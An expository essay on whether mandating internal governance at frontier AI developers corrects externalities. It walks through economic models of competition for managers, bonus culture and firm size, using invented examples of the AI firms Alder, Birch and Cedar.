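# Whether regulating firms' internal governance corrects externalities in competitive AI development

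## What internal governance is and which harms its regulation could correct

Internal governance is the arrangements a company uses to check its own decisions. It includes the board of directors, audit, risk controls, safety teams, rules for managers' pay, and protection for employees who report problems. Companies choose most of these arrangements themselves, within legal limits. Governments have recently become interested in how these choices are made by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One economic argument for intervening is that competing firms choose too little governance because part of the benefit goes to their rivals or the public. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the firm therefore doesn't take into account. Where externalities lead firms to choose too little governance, a legal minimum could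 raise welfare, though whose welfare depends on the externality.

### Inside one AI company

An imagined developer, Alder, has a new model nearly ready. Its chief executive wants to release the model in March, before its competitor Birch releases one. The head of safety has test results suggesting that the model could help an amateur break into computer networks, and wants six more weeks to check them. Alder's governance determines what happens next. The chief executive decides on releases, a safety committee can delay them, and the board of directors can overrule both. *CEO Pay Redux*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains that corporate law gives the board ultimate control of a company and the job of monitoring its managers for the shareholders.

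Alder also has an internal audit team that checks whether these arrangements work as written, such as whether the committee saw the test results or whether anyone has released a model without approval. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate these audits as cheaper than audits of the model itself and slower to go out of date, though audits of the model give more direct evidence of what it can do. Internal auditors report to a board committee, which keeps them independent of the managers whose work they examine. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that they may still lack the expertise to judge technical risks.

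Pay matters as much as formal powers. Alder's chief executive holds shares that will rise if the launch goes well. The head of product earns a bonus for shipping by the end of March, but nobody at Alder earns one for a justified delay.

Real developers often leave such matters vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Developers also use new models themselves before customers see them, so release is not the only decision to govern. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that an independent board make the final decision on internal use, based on a report by a team of company staff.

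Economists study these arrangements mainly as answers to the agency problem, which arises because a company's owners depend on managers whose interests differ from theirs and whose conduct they cannot fully observe. Owners can monitor managers and dismiss those who misbehave. They can also encourage good conduct with incentive pay, which depends on results. Acharya and Volpin (2010), in *Corporate Governance Externalities*, treat monitoring and incentive pay as substitutes, so a company with weak monitoring must pay managers more to get the same behaviour.

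The agency problem concerns owners' interests, which may differ from everyone else's. Suppose Alder's shareholders want to release the model in March, but the chief executive is more cautious. Closer shareholder monitoring would then bring the release forward. Governance in the economists' sense protects the public only where owners want caution, or where the same controls catch mistakes that nobody at the company wanted.

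### The older case for governance law

The usual argument for regulating governance does not depend on an externality. A founder who is about to sell shares has a reason to promise strict controls, because investors will supply more capital, at a lower cost, to a company whose insiders cannot take its money for themselves. After the sale, the founder has a reason to loosen the controls. Investors foresee this and charge more or refuse to invest. Acharya and Volpin call these incentives "topsy-turvy", a term they take from the economist Jean Tirole. They describe regulation in this setting as a means of commitment, because the law holds founders to a promise they would like to make but could not otherwise keep.

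The same worry arises with frontier developers, which make promises to the public as well as to investors. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety commitments in later revisions without a clear justification. Some of those changes may have been good-faith responses to what the companies learned, but outsiders cannot easily tell which ones without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

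Acharya and Volpin doubt that companies' inability to commit to better governance fully explains why governance is weak. They cite studies from Russia, the United States and elsewhere in which individual companies adopted better governance than the law required and were valued more highly. If companies can bind themselves, inability to commit cannot be what keeps governance weak, and the case for regulation must rest on some other market failure.

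Hermalin and Weisbach (2006), in *A Framework for Assessing Corporate Governance Reform*, set out where such a failure could lie. In the version that Acharya and Volpin quote, a reform can raise welfare only if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The parties have unequal information when they make their contract, as when a founder knows of a defect that investors do not.
2. Failures of governance impose externalities on third parties.
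3. The state has remedies or punishments that private parties lack, such as prison.

These are necessary conditions. A regulator who finds an externality has shown that some rule might help, but must still show that the proposed rule does. Acharya and Volpin base their argument on the externality condition, with rival firms as the third parties. In AI the third parties could equally be the public, which would change the argument considerably.

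### Three externalities

The governance externality arises because firms compete for managers. If Alder monitors its chief executive loosely and pays lavishly instead, Birch's chief executive could earn more by leaving, so Birch must pay more to keep her. Closer monitoring and lower pay at Alder would save Birch money, but Alder's owners don't count that saving when they choose how to govern the firm. Acharya and Volpin compare the increase in other firms' pay bills to pollution. The comparison is imperfect because pollution doesn't benefit the people who breathe it, whereas the money Birch overpays goes from its shareholders to its chief executive.

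A firm that develops AI faster puts pressure on its rivals through the product market. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the paper's model, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so each advance by Alder reduces Birch's profit, and Alder does not take that loss into account. Birch would still feel pressure to hurry even if Alder had excellent auditors and a modestly paid chief executive.

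Finally, accidents can harm people who are not a developer's shareholders, employees or customers. This externality does not depend on competition, because a monopolist would also ignore such harm except to the extent that the law or damage to its reputation penalized it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the related term "hazard externality" differently. In Gan's model, it is the part of the catastrophe risk from a developer's speed that falls on rival labs, each of which loses its whole stake if any lab causes a catastrophe. With three equal labs, each takes into account only one third of the hazard that its own speed adds. If the labs agreed on a common pace, they would take into account all of their joint losses but none of the losses to everyone else. Gan therefore does not treat the pace that is best for the labs together as the best pace for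 society.

Arguments for regulating AI companies often fail to distinguish between these three. Firm proof that loose monitoring at one company inflates pay at another would not help a regulator estimate the likelihood of an accident. Gomez and colleagues argue that weak access controls, inadequate oversight and flawed safety processes can raise the probability of catastrophe, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

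### Whose welfare

"Welfare" has at least three meanings in this literature. The first is investor welfare, the combined gain of the firms' owners. Dicks (2012) uses this measure in *Executive Compensation and the Role for Corporate Governance Regulation* to conclude that governance regulation can help. The second is total surplus, which adds the gains of managers and customers. The third subtracts harm to people outside the industry from total surplus.

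An example with invented numbers shows how far these can diverge. Suppose an audit team would cost Alder and Birch $2 million a year each. Alder's team would let it rely less on incentive pay and so cut its chief executive's pay by $1.5 million. It would also lower the outside option of Birch's chief executive, which would save Birch $1.5 million. Birch's team would have the same effects in reverse. Neither company sets up a team on its own, since it would spend $2 million to save $1.5 million. If a law requires both to set up teams, each spends $2 million and saves $3 million. Suppose also that the audits happen to reduce the expected harm from accidents by $5 million a year, and that customers notice no difference.

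| Effect of the law | Change, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Owners of both companies (investor welfare) | +2 |
| Both chief executives | −6 |
| Customers | 0 |
| Total surplus | −4 |
| Reduction in expected harm to outsiders | +5 |
| Total surplus less harm to outsiders | +1 |

The law raises investor welfare but lowers total surplus when harm to outsiders is excluded. The pay cut only transfers money from managers to owners, while the audits take up time the auditors could have spent on other work. When harm to outsiders is included, the law produces a net benefit, but only because the audits reduce that expected harm by $5 million. If they reduced it by only $3 million, the law would produce a net loss, even though owners would gain just as much.

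Acharya and Volpin concede in a footnote that, in their model, a government that wanted to maximise total surplus would mandate the lowest possible level of governance. This weakens the case for regulation less when governance changes what firms produce. In one such case they describe, a minimum standard lets a new firm enter the market, and total surplus can rise. But a claim that regulation "improves welfare" is not much use to a policymaker who doesn't know whose welfare improves.

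### Four kinds of rule

A governance floor is a legal minimum of internal governance that every covered firm must meet. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires audit committees for companies listed in the United States. A floor on monitoring acts directly on the governance externality. Acharya and Volpin find that a well-chosen floor helps both firms if they are identical, but can harm a firm for which monitoring is expensive and which had already chosen its own best level.

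A speed rule limits how fast firms develop AI, regardless of how their boards and audits are set up. Gan's version sets the share of computing power that every lab may devote to making models more capable. The difference between a speed rule and governance regulation matters for current policy because the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Gan argues that writing it into law would make those arrangements binding but still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

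A disclosure rule requires a company to publish what it does but leaves it largely free to decide what to do. California's SB 53 is mostly this type of rule. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A vague framework contains few specific commitments to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

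Liability makes a company pay for harm it has already caused. In principle it is the most direct way to address accidents, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take all of it into account. But *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that AI systems are opaque, which makes causation hard to establish and lawsuits difficult and costly. A company also cannot pay damages beyond its assets and insurance coverage, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

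### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on. Acharya and Volpin's result, for example, depends on managerial talent being scarce. Models are much less reliable for estimating the size of an effect. Gan attributes 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing to the contest for commercial leadership when the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, but only 44 percent when the assumed probability is 25 percent.

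Experiments can isolate causes because the experimenter changes one condition and holds the others constant, but this requires a simple game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) acknowledges that its race was short and stylised, and that its central findings came from analyses that had not been registered in advance. The design also focused on private risk. Such results bear on why competitors gamble with their own prospects, but only by analogy on why they would gamble with other people's.

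Governance rules in other industries provide evidence from real companies under binding law. Much of this research measures pay or company value, so it is mainly evidence about investor welfare, and rival explanations are hard to rule out. For example, Acharya and Volpin correctly predict that companies in the same country tend to choose similar governance, but they acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if companies saw no point in adopting voluntary standards that investors would not believe.

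The evidence from AI developers bears most directly on the question, but it is also the thinnest. Much of it consists of published policies, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Most efforts to manage AI risk are also still voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so there are few binding rules whose effects can be measured. The report calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

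## Models of firms competing for managers and staff

Acharya and Volpin derive the governance externality from a model in which two firms compete for managers. They start with a single firm that faces no competition and trades off monitoring against pay.

### Paying a manager or watching one

The owners first choose a level of governance, g, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that they can catch and dismiss a manager who misbehaves. Governance costs them Kg²/2, so each further step costs more than the last, and a larger K makes monitoring more expensive. The owners then offer a wage. A manager who does what the owners want produces some expected output. One who misbehaves produces nothing for them but enjoys a private benefit worth B, perhaps from neglecting the job or steering money to a favourite project, and loses that benefit if caught.

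Misbehaviour is therefore worth (1 − g)B to the manager on average, and the owners must offer expected pay of at least that much to prevent it. They can't use fines, because managers in the model start with no wealth. If B is 1 and nobody monitors, good behaviour costs the owners 1. If the owners monitor enough to catch misbehaviour half the time, good behaviour costs them 0.5 plus the cost of monitoring.

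At any level g, a small increase in monitoring reduces the manager's pay at a rate of B and adds costs at a rate of Kg. Owners who could dictate terms would choose g = B/K, where the two rates are equal. But managers usually have some bargaining power. Acharya and Volpin represent it by μ, the probability that a manager who rejects the firm's first offer gets to name the terms, in which case the manager claims the whole expected output. Part of the manager's pay then depends on the threat to reject the offer, which monitoring can't weaken, so monitoring saves the owners less and they reduce it to (1 − μ)B/K.

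### Two firms and too few managers

Now suppose there are two firms, Alder and Birch, and two good managers. Each firm has room for both, so there are four positions for two people. Acharya and Volpin call this shortage their critical assumption, because without it no firm would have reason to bid for another's manager.

Alder makes its manager an offer. If she turns it down, one of three things happens. With probability π, she meets Birch, which makes her an offer of its own. With probability μ, she names her terms to Alder. Otherwise Alder makes a second and final offer. Neither firm would offer more at this last stage than it needs to deter misbehaviour, so Birch's offer is worth (1 − g of Birch)B and Alder's final offer is worth (1 − g of Alder)B. To keep her in the first place, Alder must match the average of the three outcomes:

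Pay at Alder = π(1 − g of Birch)B + μ(expected output) + (1 − π − μ)(1 − g of Alder)B

The first term is the governance externality. It grows as Birch monitors less, and Alder can do nothing about it.

Alder can affect only the last term. A small increase in Alder's monitoring saves it pay at a rate of (1 − π − μ)B and costs Kg. Setting the two equal gives Alder's choice, and Birch's too if its costs are the same:

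g = (1 − π − μ)B/K

A firm with no rival would choose (1 − μ)B/K. The two expressions differ by πB/K because Alder's monitoring also cuts Birch's pay bill at a rate of πB, and Alder does not count that saving. The gap grows as rivals bid for each other's managers more often.

### A worked example

Suppose B is 1, K is 2 and expected output is 3. A manager who rejects an offer has a 30 percent chance of hearing from the other firm (π = 0.3) and a 10 percent chance of naming her own terms (μ = 0.1). Each firm then chooses g = 0.6/2 = 0.30. Expected pay is 0.93, made up of 0.21 for the rival's possible offer, 0.30 for the manager's bargaining power and 0.42 for the firm's own final offer. Monitoring costs another 0.09, so the owners' total cost is 1.02. The table shows the results at other levels.

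| Monitoring | Expected pay | Monitoring cost | Owners' total cost | Output less monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Alder at 0.45, Birch at 0.30: Alder | 0.84 | 0.2025 | 1.0425 | 2.7975 |
| Alder at 0.45, Birch at 0.30: Birch | 0.885 | 0.09 | 0.975 | 2.91 |
| Both firms at 0.45 | 0.795 | 0.2025 | 0.9975 | 2.7975 |
| Both firms at 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 |

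If Alder alone raises its monitoring to 0.45, its costs rise by 0.0225 while Birch saves 0.045. Neither firm will raise its monitoring alone, even though both would be better off if both did. A law that required 0.45 would cut each firm's cost to 0.9975.

The best common floor for owners is 0.45, because each firm would choose that level if it had no rival. Acharya and Volpin suggest a floor of B/K for identical firms, which is 0.50 here, and call the result first best. That floor would cost each firm 1.00, slightly more than at 0.45, because B/K is the lowest-cost level only for owners whose managers have no bargaining power. In this example, any floor between 0.30 and 0.60 would leave owners better off than no law, and a floor above 0.60 would leave them worse off. Acharya and Volpin doubt that regulators have the knowledge or the incentive to choose well, and they suggest that the Sarbanes-Oxley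 Act may have gone too far.

The owners also gain little. A floor of 0.45 saves each firm about 2 percent of its cost, but each manager loses 0.135, six times what the owners gain. The rest of the managers' loss, 0.1125 per firm, pays for monitoring.

### Why the surplus falls

Managers behave well in every row of the table, and each produces 3. Governance in this model changes how much owners spend to get good behaviour, but not what the firm does. Since pay is only a transfer, total surplus is output minus the cost of monitoring. It falls from 2.91 to 2.7975 per firm when a floor raises monitoring to 0.45, and it is highest when no owner monitors and all rely entirely on generous pay.

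This is the reasoning behind the footnote in which Acharya and Volpin concede that maximising total surplus would call for the least governance possible. A government with that aim would need to cap governance, since firms left alone choose a level of 0.30. Few people would want such a cap, but the footnote shows that the model supports a minimum level of governance only if money that goes to owners counts and money that goes to managers does not. The two-firm model leaves out effects on market entry and on outsiders that could change this conclusion.

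Even a regulator who cared only about owners would have reason to consider capping pay before regulating governance. Acharya and Volpin's equations imply that a legal cap on expected pay of 0.80 would leave monitoring at 0.30 and cut each firm's cost from 1.02 to 0.80, because the manager could no longer threaten to demand the whole output. A cap of 0.60 would also raise monitoring to 0.40, since pay alone could no longer deter misbehaviour. Each firm's cost would then be 0.76, well below its cost under any governance floor. Pay caps look this good partly because pay in the model only deters misbehaviour and keeps the manager from leaving. It doesn't influence how she divides her time or which firm would make the best use of her.

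### When one firm's monitoring raises another's

Acharya and Volpin describe governance choices as strategic complements, meaning that more governance at one firm can make more governance worthwhile at another. This is because Alder must pay its manager enough both to deter misbehaviour and to keep her, so the larger of these two amounts sets her pay. When Birch's governance is lax, keeping her takes more pay than deterring misbehaviour. Monitoring then saves Alder pay at a rate of only (1 − π − μ)B, since it does not reduce Birch's offer. When Birch's governance is strict, its offers are poor, and deterring misbehaviour takes more pay than keeping her. Monitoring then saves Alder the full B, so Alder does more of it.

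The worked example doesn't show this effect. Its managers have a 10 percent chance of claiming an output of 3, which makes keeping them the more expensive requirement whatever the rival does. If Birch moved to 0.45, Alder would stay at 0.30 and keep the saving. If that chance were 2 percent instead, Alder would choose 0.34 as long as Birch stayed below about 0.50. Above that point, Alder would move up with Birch, reaching 0.50 when Birch reached about 0.67.

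Whether firms' choices reinforce each other matters for laws that cover only some firms. If they do, a monitoring floor for Birch also raises monitoring at Alder. If they don't, Alder pays its managers less but doesn't monitor more. In the special case where managers have no bargaining power and the other numbers are unchanged, the two firms could settle at any common level of monitoring between 0.35 and 0.50. A temporary law that moved them to 0.50 could then have a permanent effect, because they would have no reason to go back.

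A government could instead make it harder for managers to change jobs. If π fell to zero in the example, both firms would choose 0.45 without any governance law. Acharya and Volpin present this implication as a limitation of their model. They note that a country with little or no market for managers, such as Japan, might gain from managers who expect to live with the consequences of their decisions, but might also entrench bad managers and keep good ones from the firms that need them most.

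### Bonuses and work that is hard to measure

Sandy Weill, the former chief executive of Citigroup, told the US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis how banks came to adopt dangerous pay schemes. "Well, this one's doing it, so how can I not do it," he said, adding that people would otherwise leave. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) starts from this remark. The problem Weill describes resembles the governance externality, but in the paper's model competition also changes what employees do at work, so the loss is more than a transfer.

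The firms' employees do some work that employers can measure and reward with a bonus, such as generating sales or trading profits, and some that employers can't measure, such as cooperating, investing for the long term and avoiding excessive risk. Employees do some of the unmeasured work anyway, out of conscience or concern for their reputation. Effort on one kind of work makes the other more tiring, so a higher bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured work. Each job has a best bonus rate, which balances the two kinds of work.

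If employers could see how talented each person was, competition would raise fixed salaries and leave the bonus rate unchanged. Because they can't, a firm that offered a large salary to talented applicants would also attract less talented people claiming to be talented. A large bonus with a modest salary discourages them, because they would earn less of the bonus. Competing firms therefore raise the bonus rate for talented employees until nobody else wants their contract. A single employer distorts bonuses in the opposite direction. It weakens the bonuses in the contract for less talented employees so that talented people find that contract less tempting and can be paid less.

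An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each unit of effort, on measured or unmeasured work, is worth 1 to the firm. The employee's disutility from effort a on unmeasured work and b on measured work is a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2. Conscience gives the employee a benefit of 0.5 per unit of unmeasured effort, and a talented employee produces 0.3 more measured output than others for the same effort. The best bonus rate is then 50 percent of measured output. Competition raises the rate to 80 percent for talented employees.

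| Bonus rate for talented employees | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (best) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80 percent (competition) | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Measured effort more than doubles and unmeasured effort falls by 60 percent. The firm and employee together gain 9 percent less from this effort. If one employee in five is talented, the total loss is about seven times the loss a single employer would cause.

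Bénabou and Tirole find that competition does more damage than a single employer when unmeasured work is valuable, when efforts on measured and unmeasured work interfere strongly with each other, and when talented people are few or not much better than the rest. If all the work were measurable, competition would always be better. They also find that as it becomes easier to change employers, and competition therefore intensifies, total surplus first rises and then falls.

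In this model, intense competition lowers total surplus even without counting harm to outsiders. This loss is a stronger argument for intervention than the pay costs that one firm imposes on another. The loss is larger if the neglected work also protects the public. But the intervention that Bénabou and Tirole study is a limit on pay, and more monitoring by owners would help only if it let them see the neglected work.

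A cap at the best bonus rate, 50 percent in the example, removes the distortion completely if firms have no other way to sort applicants. But firms may be able to sort them with perks, and Bénabou and Tirole mention freedom to do outside consulting, seats on other companies' boards and easier terms for quitting. Whether a cap helps depends on how differently people value such perks. Suppose a perk that costs a firm $1 is worth 60 cents to talented employees and 40 cents to others. In the example, firms would respond to a cap by competing with the perk, and any binding cap would make matters worse because the perk wastes more than the bonus did. If the perk were instead worth 55 cents to the others, it would hardly sort applicants at all, so firms would not use it and the cap would work. A small tax on total earnings is safer because it always raises welfare in the model. It reduces the need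 to sort people through bonuses without pushing firms towards perks.

Deferred pay should help with work whose results take years to appear. In a second version of the model, employers can measure both kinds of work but measure one of them badly, and employees dislike pay that depends on luck. Competition then raises the rewards for both kinds of work, but it can raise the reward for easily measured work so much more that effort on the other still falls. Bénabou and Tirole use this version to explain why firms make so little use of deferred pay and clawbacks (rules for taking pay back later). Each firm would like to use them more but can't while its rivals don't. A law that required more deferred pay would shift some effort back to long-term work, but it would also expose employees to more risk. Reducing short-term bonuses would shift effort back without adding that risk.

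Internal governance could also help in the second version. The distortion towards easily measured work grows as measurements of other work become noisier. An audit team that could tell careful work from careless work would reduce that noise, allowing the firm to reward care directly. The audit would have to examine the quality of the work, because counting completed forms would only add another easily measured task.

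Competition for employees does less harm when they differ in conscientiousness rather than in productivity, because it does not set off the same escalation in bonuses. Bénabou and Tirole model employees who are equally productive at measured work but differ in how much they care about unmeasured work. They find that competing employers offer each type the right bonus, while a single employer sets the bonus too high for the less motivated type.

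### Managers who leave before the risks show

A firm may also misjudge people because they don't stay long enough. Acharya, Pagano and Volpin (2016), in *Seeking Alpha*, study managers who switch employers to delay the discovery of how good they are. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for returns from skill rather than from taking risks.) Managers in this model are honest and firms monitor them well enough, but a project's risks appear late, and by then the manager who started it may work somewhere else.

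In one of the paper's numerical illustrations of the incentive, a skilled manager earns the firm 3 on a demanding project and an unskilled one earns it 0.5. A plain project yields 1 whoever runs it. Four in ten managers are skilled, but at first nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which. A manager of unknown skill earns the firm 1.5 on average on the demanding project, so the firm assigns him to it. Completing the project reveals his skill. Rival firms will then pay up to 3 for him if he is skilled and only 1 if he is not, so he can expect 1.8 in the next period.

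If he leaves early, the project's outcome reflects his skill only one time in five and is otherwise a matter of luck. His next employer will pay him 1.8 after a good outcome and 1.3 after a bad one, or 1.5 on average. Acharya and colleagues calculate that managers in this example will accept this lower but safer income if their coefficient of relative risk aversion, the standard measure of how much someone dislikes risk, is above about 1.4. When managers are this cautious, unskilled ones keep running projects that are too difficult for them, which costs the economy the lost 0.3 and exposes everyone else to more risk.

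If managers could not leave, a firm would solve the problem by paying all of them 1.8 once it knew their skill. The skilled would subsidise the unskilled, and nobody would gain by hiding their skill level. Competition prevents this because a rival would hire away the skilled managers and leave the firm with overpaid unskilled ones.

A pay cap of 1.8 restores the arrangement, because no rival can outbid the firm for its best people and managers no longer have a reason to move. Acharya and colleagues point out that managers themselves would be better off on average, since each faced the risk of turning out to be unskilled. The cap serves a different purpose from Bénabou and Tirole's bonus cap, which rebalances effort between tasks. A cap on bonuses alone would not stop a rival from poaching managers with a higher salary.

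Acharya and colleagues are less encouraging about deferred pay. A firm could withhold a manager's pay until the project ended and cancel it if he left, which would make him more likely to stay. But no firm in their model offers such a contract, because firms compete to hire managers, and managers who expect to move prefer an employer that lets them. If a law imposed the contract on every firm, output would rise as firms discovered who was skilled, but managers would bear an uninsured risk that they had been willing to pay to avoid. New employers can also undo deferral by compensating recruits for the pay they forfeit. The Bank of England was considering tighter rules on these "bonus buyouts" in 2016.

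The argument for limiting moves weakens if either of two assumptions changes. If every manager knew his own skill from the start, the skilled ones would stay to prove it, and the rest would reveal their lack of skill by leaving. If many first jobs are bad matches, the gain from letting people find better ones outweighs the loss from slower learning about skill. Acharya and colleagues add that a cap could discourage people from acquiring skills, and that limits on moving could give employers too much power over staff.

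### Applying the models to AI companies

None of these three models describes an AI company, so applying them to one requires inference. The first difficulty is deciding who the manager is. In Acharya and Volpin's model, the manager is someone whom owners can dismiss and a rival might hire. That describes a professional chief executive but not a founder who controls the board, because nobody can dismiss him, however good the auditors are. He is also unlikely to join a rival. His outside option is to start another company, and what investors would pay for that depends little on how strictly Birch monitors its managers.

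Senior researchers fit the shortage assumption better, since only a few people can do their work and several companies want them. But governance may affect only a small part of their pay. Suppose the expected output in the worked example were 30 instead of 3. The monitoring formula does not contain output, so each firm would still choose 0.30. Expected pay would rise from 0.93 to 3.63, and nearly all of the increase would come from the employee's bargaining power over a valuable product. A floor of 0.45 would still save 0.135 in pay, but that would now be less than 4 percent of the total. If AI companies pay researchers enormous sums because their work is that valuable, stricter governance at rival companies will do little to lower their pay.

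Bénabou and Tirole's model seems closer to the problem, although only part of safety work matches its unmeasured task. A company can count the tests a team ran and the faults it fixed, but it can't easily tell whether an engineer spent an extra week on a strange result, or whether a product manager warned the safety team about a problem before launch. A bonus for shipping would crowd out these unmeasured efforts. The engineer and the product manager both do measured and unmeasured work, as the model requires.

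If dedicated safety staff earn no bonus for shipping, their pay doesn't draw them away from careful work. Competition to hire them may also be fairly harmless if they differ mainly in how much they care. The greater danger is that colleagues with bonuses at stake may give them late or incomplete information, and managers may give them too little computing power. More money for the safety team won't fix these problems if everyone else's bonus still depends on the launch date.

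A cap on bonuses for AI researchers could easily backfire. Companies could instead compete by offering computing power for a researcher's own projects or freedom to publish, and the most talented researchers would probably value both far more than others do. Bénabou and Tirole find that a cap does harm under this condition. Worse, a company that can't offer a star researcher more money might offer less review of her experiments, which would weaken the governance that regulators wanted to strengthen.

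Deferred pay can deter risks like model theft or faulty products, which might come to light within two or three years, while the person responsible still has pay to lose. Rare catastrophes are harder to deter. Suppose Alder's head of product stands to earn $1 million for shipping by the end of March, with half of it deferred for three years and cancelled after a serious accident. If skipping the last tests raises the chance of such an accident by one percentage point, it costs him $5,000 on average, while missing the deadline costs him $1 million. Keeping him longer wouldn't reveal much about his judgement either, because most careless decisions about rare events end well. Acharya and colleagues assume that risks show by the end of the project if the manager stays, which isn't true of rare catastrophes.

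The largest problem for all three models arises when the owners themselves want speed. For Acharya and Volpin, misbehaviour is anything a manager prefers and the owners don't, so a cautious chief executive misbehaves if she delays a release that the owners want in March. In their model she would release in March at any level of governance, because the owners pay her enough to ensure it. A governance floor would only reduce how much they have to pay her to comply.

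In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the result depends on how much the owners value careful work. Suppose they value it as in the example above, and each unit of it also saves outsiders 0.2. The best bonus rate for society would then be 40 percent, but a cap agreed between firms and their staff would be 50 percent. If the owners didn't value careful work at all, they would want to pay talented employees the full value of their measured output as a bonus, even if no other company were hiring. Competition for staff would then no longer explain the neglect of careful work, and limiting that competition would not correct it. The regulator would have to make carelessness expensive for the owners, or give the power to delay a release to someone the owners can't dismiss for using it.

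## Models of firm size and disclosure

A governance floor that would help two identical firms may hurt one of two firms that differ, and competing employers usually differ in size and in what monitoring costs them. Firm size is central to Dicks's argument in *Executive Compensation and the Role for Corporate Governance Regulation*. Acharya and Volpin, who arrived at the governance externality independently, summarise an early draft of the paper. In their summary, larger firms hire more talented managers. Each manager's outside option is a job at the next smaller firm, so her employer must match what that firm would pay her. Managers of large firms therefore earn more, and the owners of large firms have more to gain from governance. Owners of small firms don't count the savings that their governance would bring to larger firms.

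### How a small firm raises everyone's pay

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, Alder is the largest of three developers, Birch is in the middle and Cedar is the smallest. Alder and Birch already have audit teams. Cedar has none and must pay its manager $2 million a year to make good behaviour worthwhile for her. An audit team would cost Cedar $0.8 million and cut her pay by only $0.5 million, so Cedar does without one.

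Birch's manager is more talented than Cedar's and would earn Cedar $1 million more. Cedar would pay up to $3 million for her, so Birch must match that. Alder's manager would earn Birch $3 million more than Birch's own manager does, so Birch would pay up to $6 million for her, and Alder must match that.

Suppose a law requires all three companies to have audit teams. Cedar pays its own manager $1.5 million and would offer Birch's manager only $2.5 million. Birch's best offer to Alder's manager then falls to $5.5 million.

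| Company | Pay before, $ million | Pay after | New audit cost | Owners' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Birch | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Cedar | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

Together, the owners gain $0.7 million, although Cedar's owners lose. The managers lose $1.5 million, so total surplus falls by the cost of Cedar's audit team. The example covers only the effect of Cedar's governance and leaves out how Alder and Birch choose their own.

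Dicks finds the same pattern of winners and losers. When a governance rule binds, large firms gain value, small firms lose it, and all firms cut incentive pay. Smaller firms put pressure on larger firms' pay, so Cedar's lax governance costs Alder money, but nothing Alder does affects Cedar.

That depends on better managers working at larger firms. Acharya, Gabarro and Volpin (2013), in *Competition for Managers, Corporate Governance and Incentive Compensation*, find instead that better managers end up at firms with weaker governance. If so, the firm that pushes up everyone's pay could be large, and a regulator who looked for it among small firms would miss it.

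### One floor for unequal firms

In Acharya and Volpin's two-firm model, firms differ in the cost of monitoring rather than in size. A small firm may well have the higher cost relative to its size, since an audit team costs much the same whether it serves fifty employees or five thousand. Suppose the monitoring cost K is 2 at Alder and 6 at Birch. The other numbers match the earlier worked example, except that a manager who rejects an offer now has only a 1 percent chance of setting her own terms.

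Without a law, Alder monitors at 0.345, which is strict but still too low, and Birch monitors at 0.167, the level that suits it best (B/K). Birch can choose this level because Alder's monitoring makes its offers too poor to tempt Birch's manager.

| Floor | Alder's total cost | Birch's total cost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.917 | 1.768 |
| 0.2 | 0.841 | 0.920 | 1.761 |
| 0.4 | 0.784 | 1.104 | 1.888 |

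A floor of 0.2 binds only on Birch. It raises Birch's cost by 0.003 and lowers Alder's by 0.010, a small net gain for owners. A floor of 0.4 lowers Alder's cost far more, but it raises Birch's by 0.187, nearly three times Alder's saving. Any common floor leaves Birch worse off. The best one, about 0.22, would lower the two firms' combined cost by less than half of one percent, and a floor above about 0.27 would raise it.

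Acharya and Volpin conclude that "one size does not fit all" and find that the externality does the most damage among similar firms. If Alder's K were 4 instead of 2, its monitoring would be too weak to protect Birch from expensive counter-offers, and both firms would monitor too little. A floor is therefore easier to justify for a few large developers with similar costs than for a whole industry.

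Some economists doubt that such effects call for regulation. Goshen and Levit (2019), in *Irrelevance Of Governance Structure*, model firms that compete for resources such as skilled employees and intellectual property. When shareholders can easily fire managers, disloyal managers stop wasting money on bad projects, but loyal ones also avoid good projects for fear that shareholders will misjudge them. When shareholders can't fire them, both kinds of managers invest more and bid up the price of resources.

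If investing loses money on average, shareholders tighten control, demand falls and resources become cheaper. If investing makes money, they loosen control and the price of resources rises. The market settles where investment breaks even, and strict and lax firms are worth the same. One firm's governance still affects others through the price, but a regulator can't improve on the outcome.

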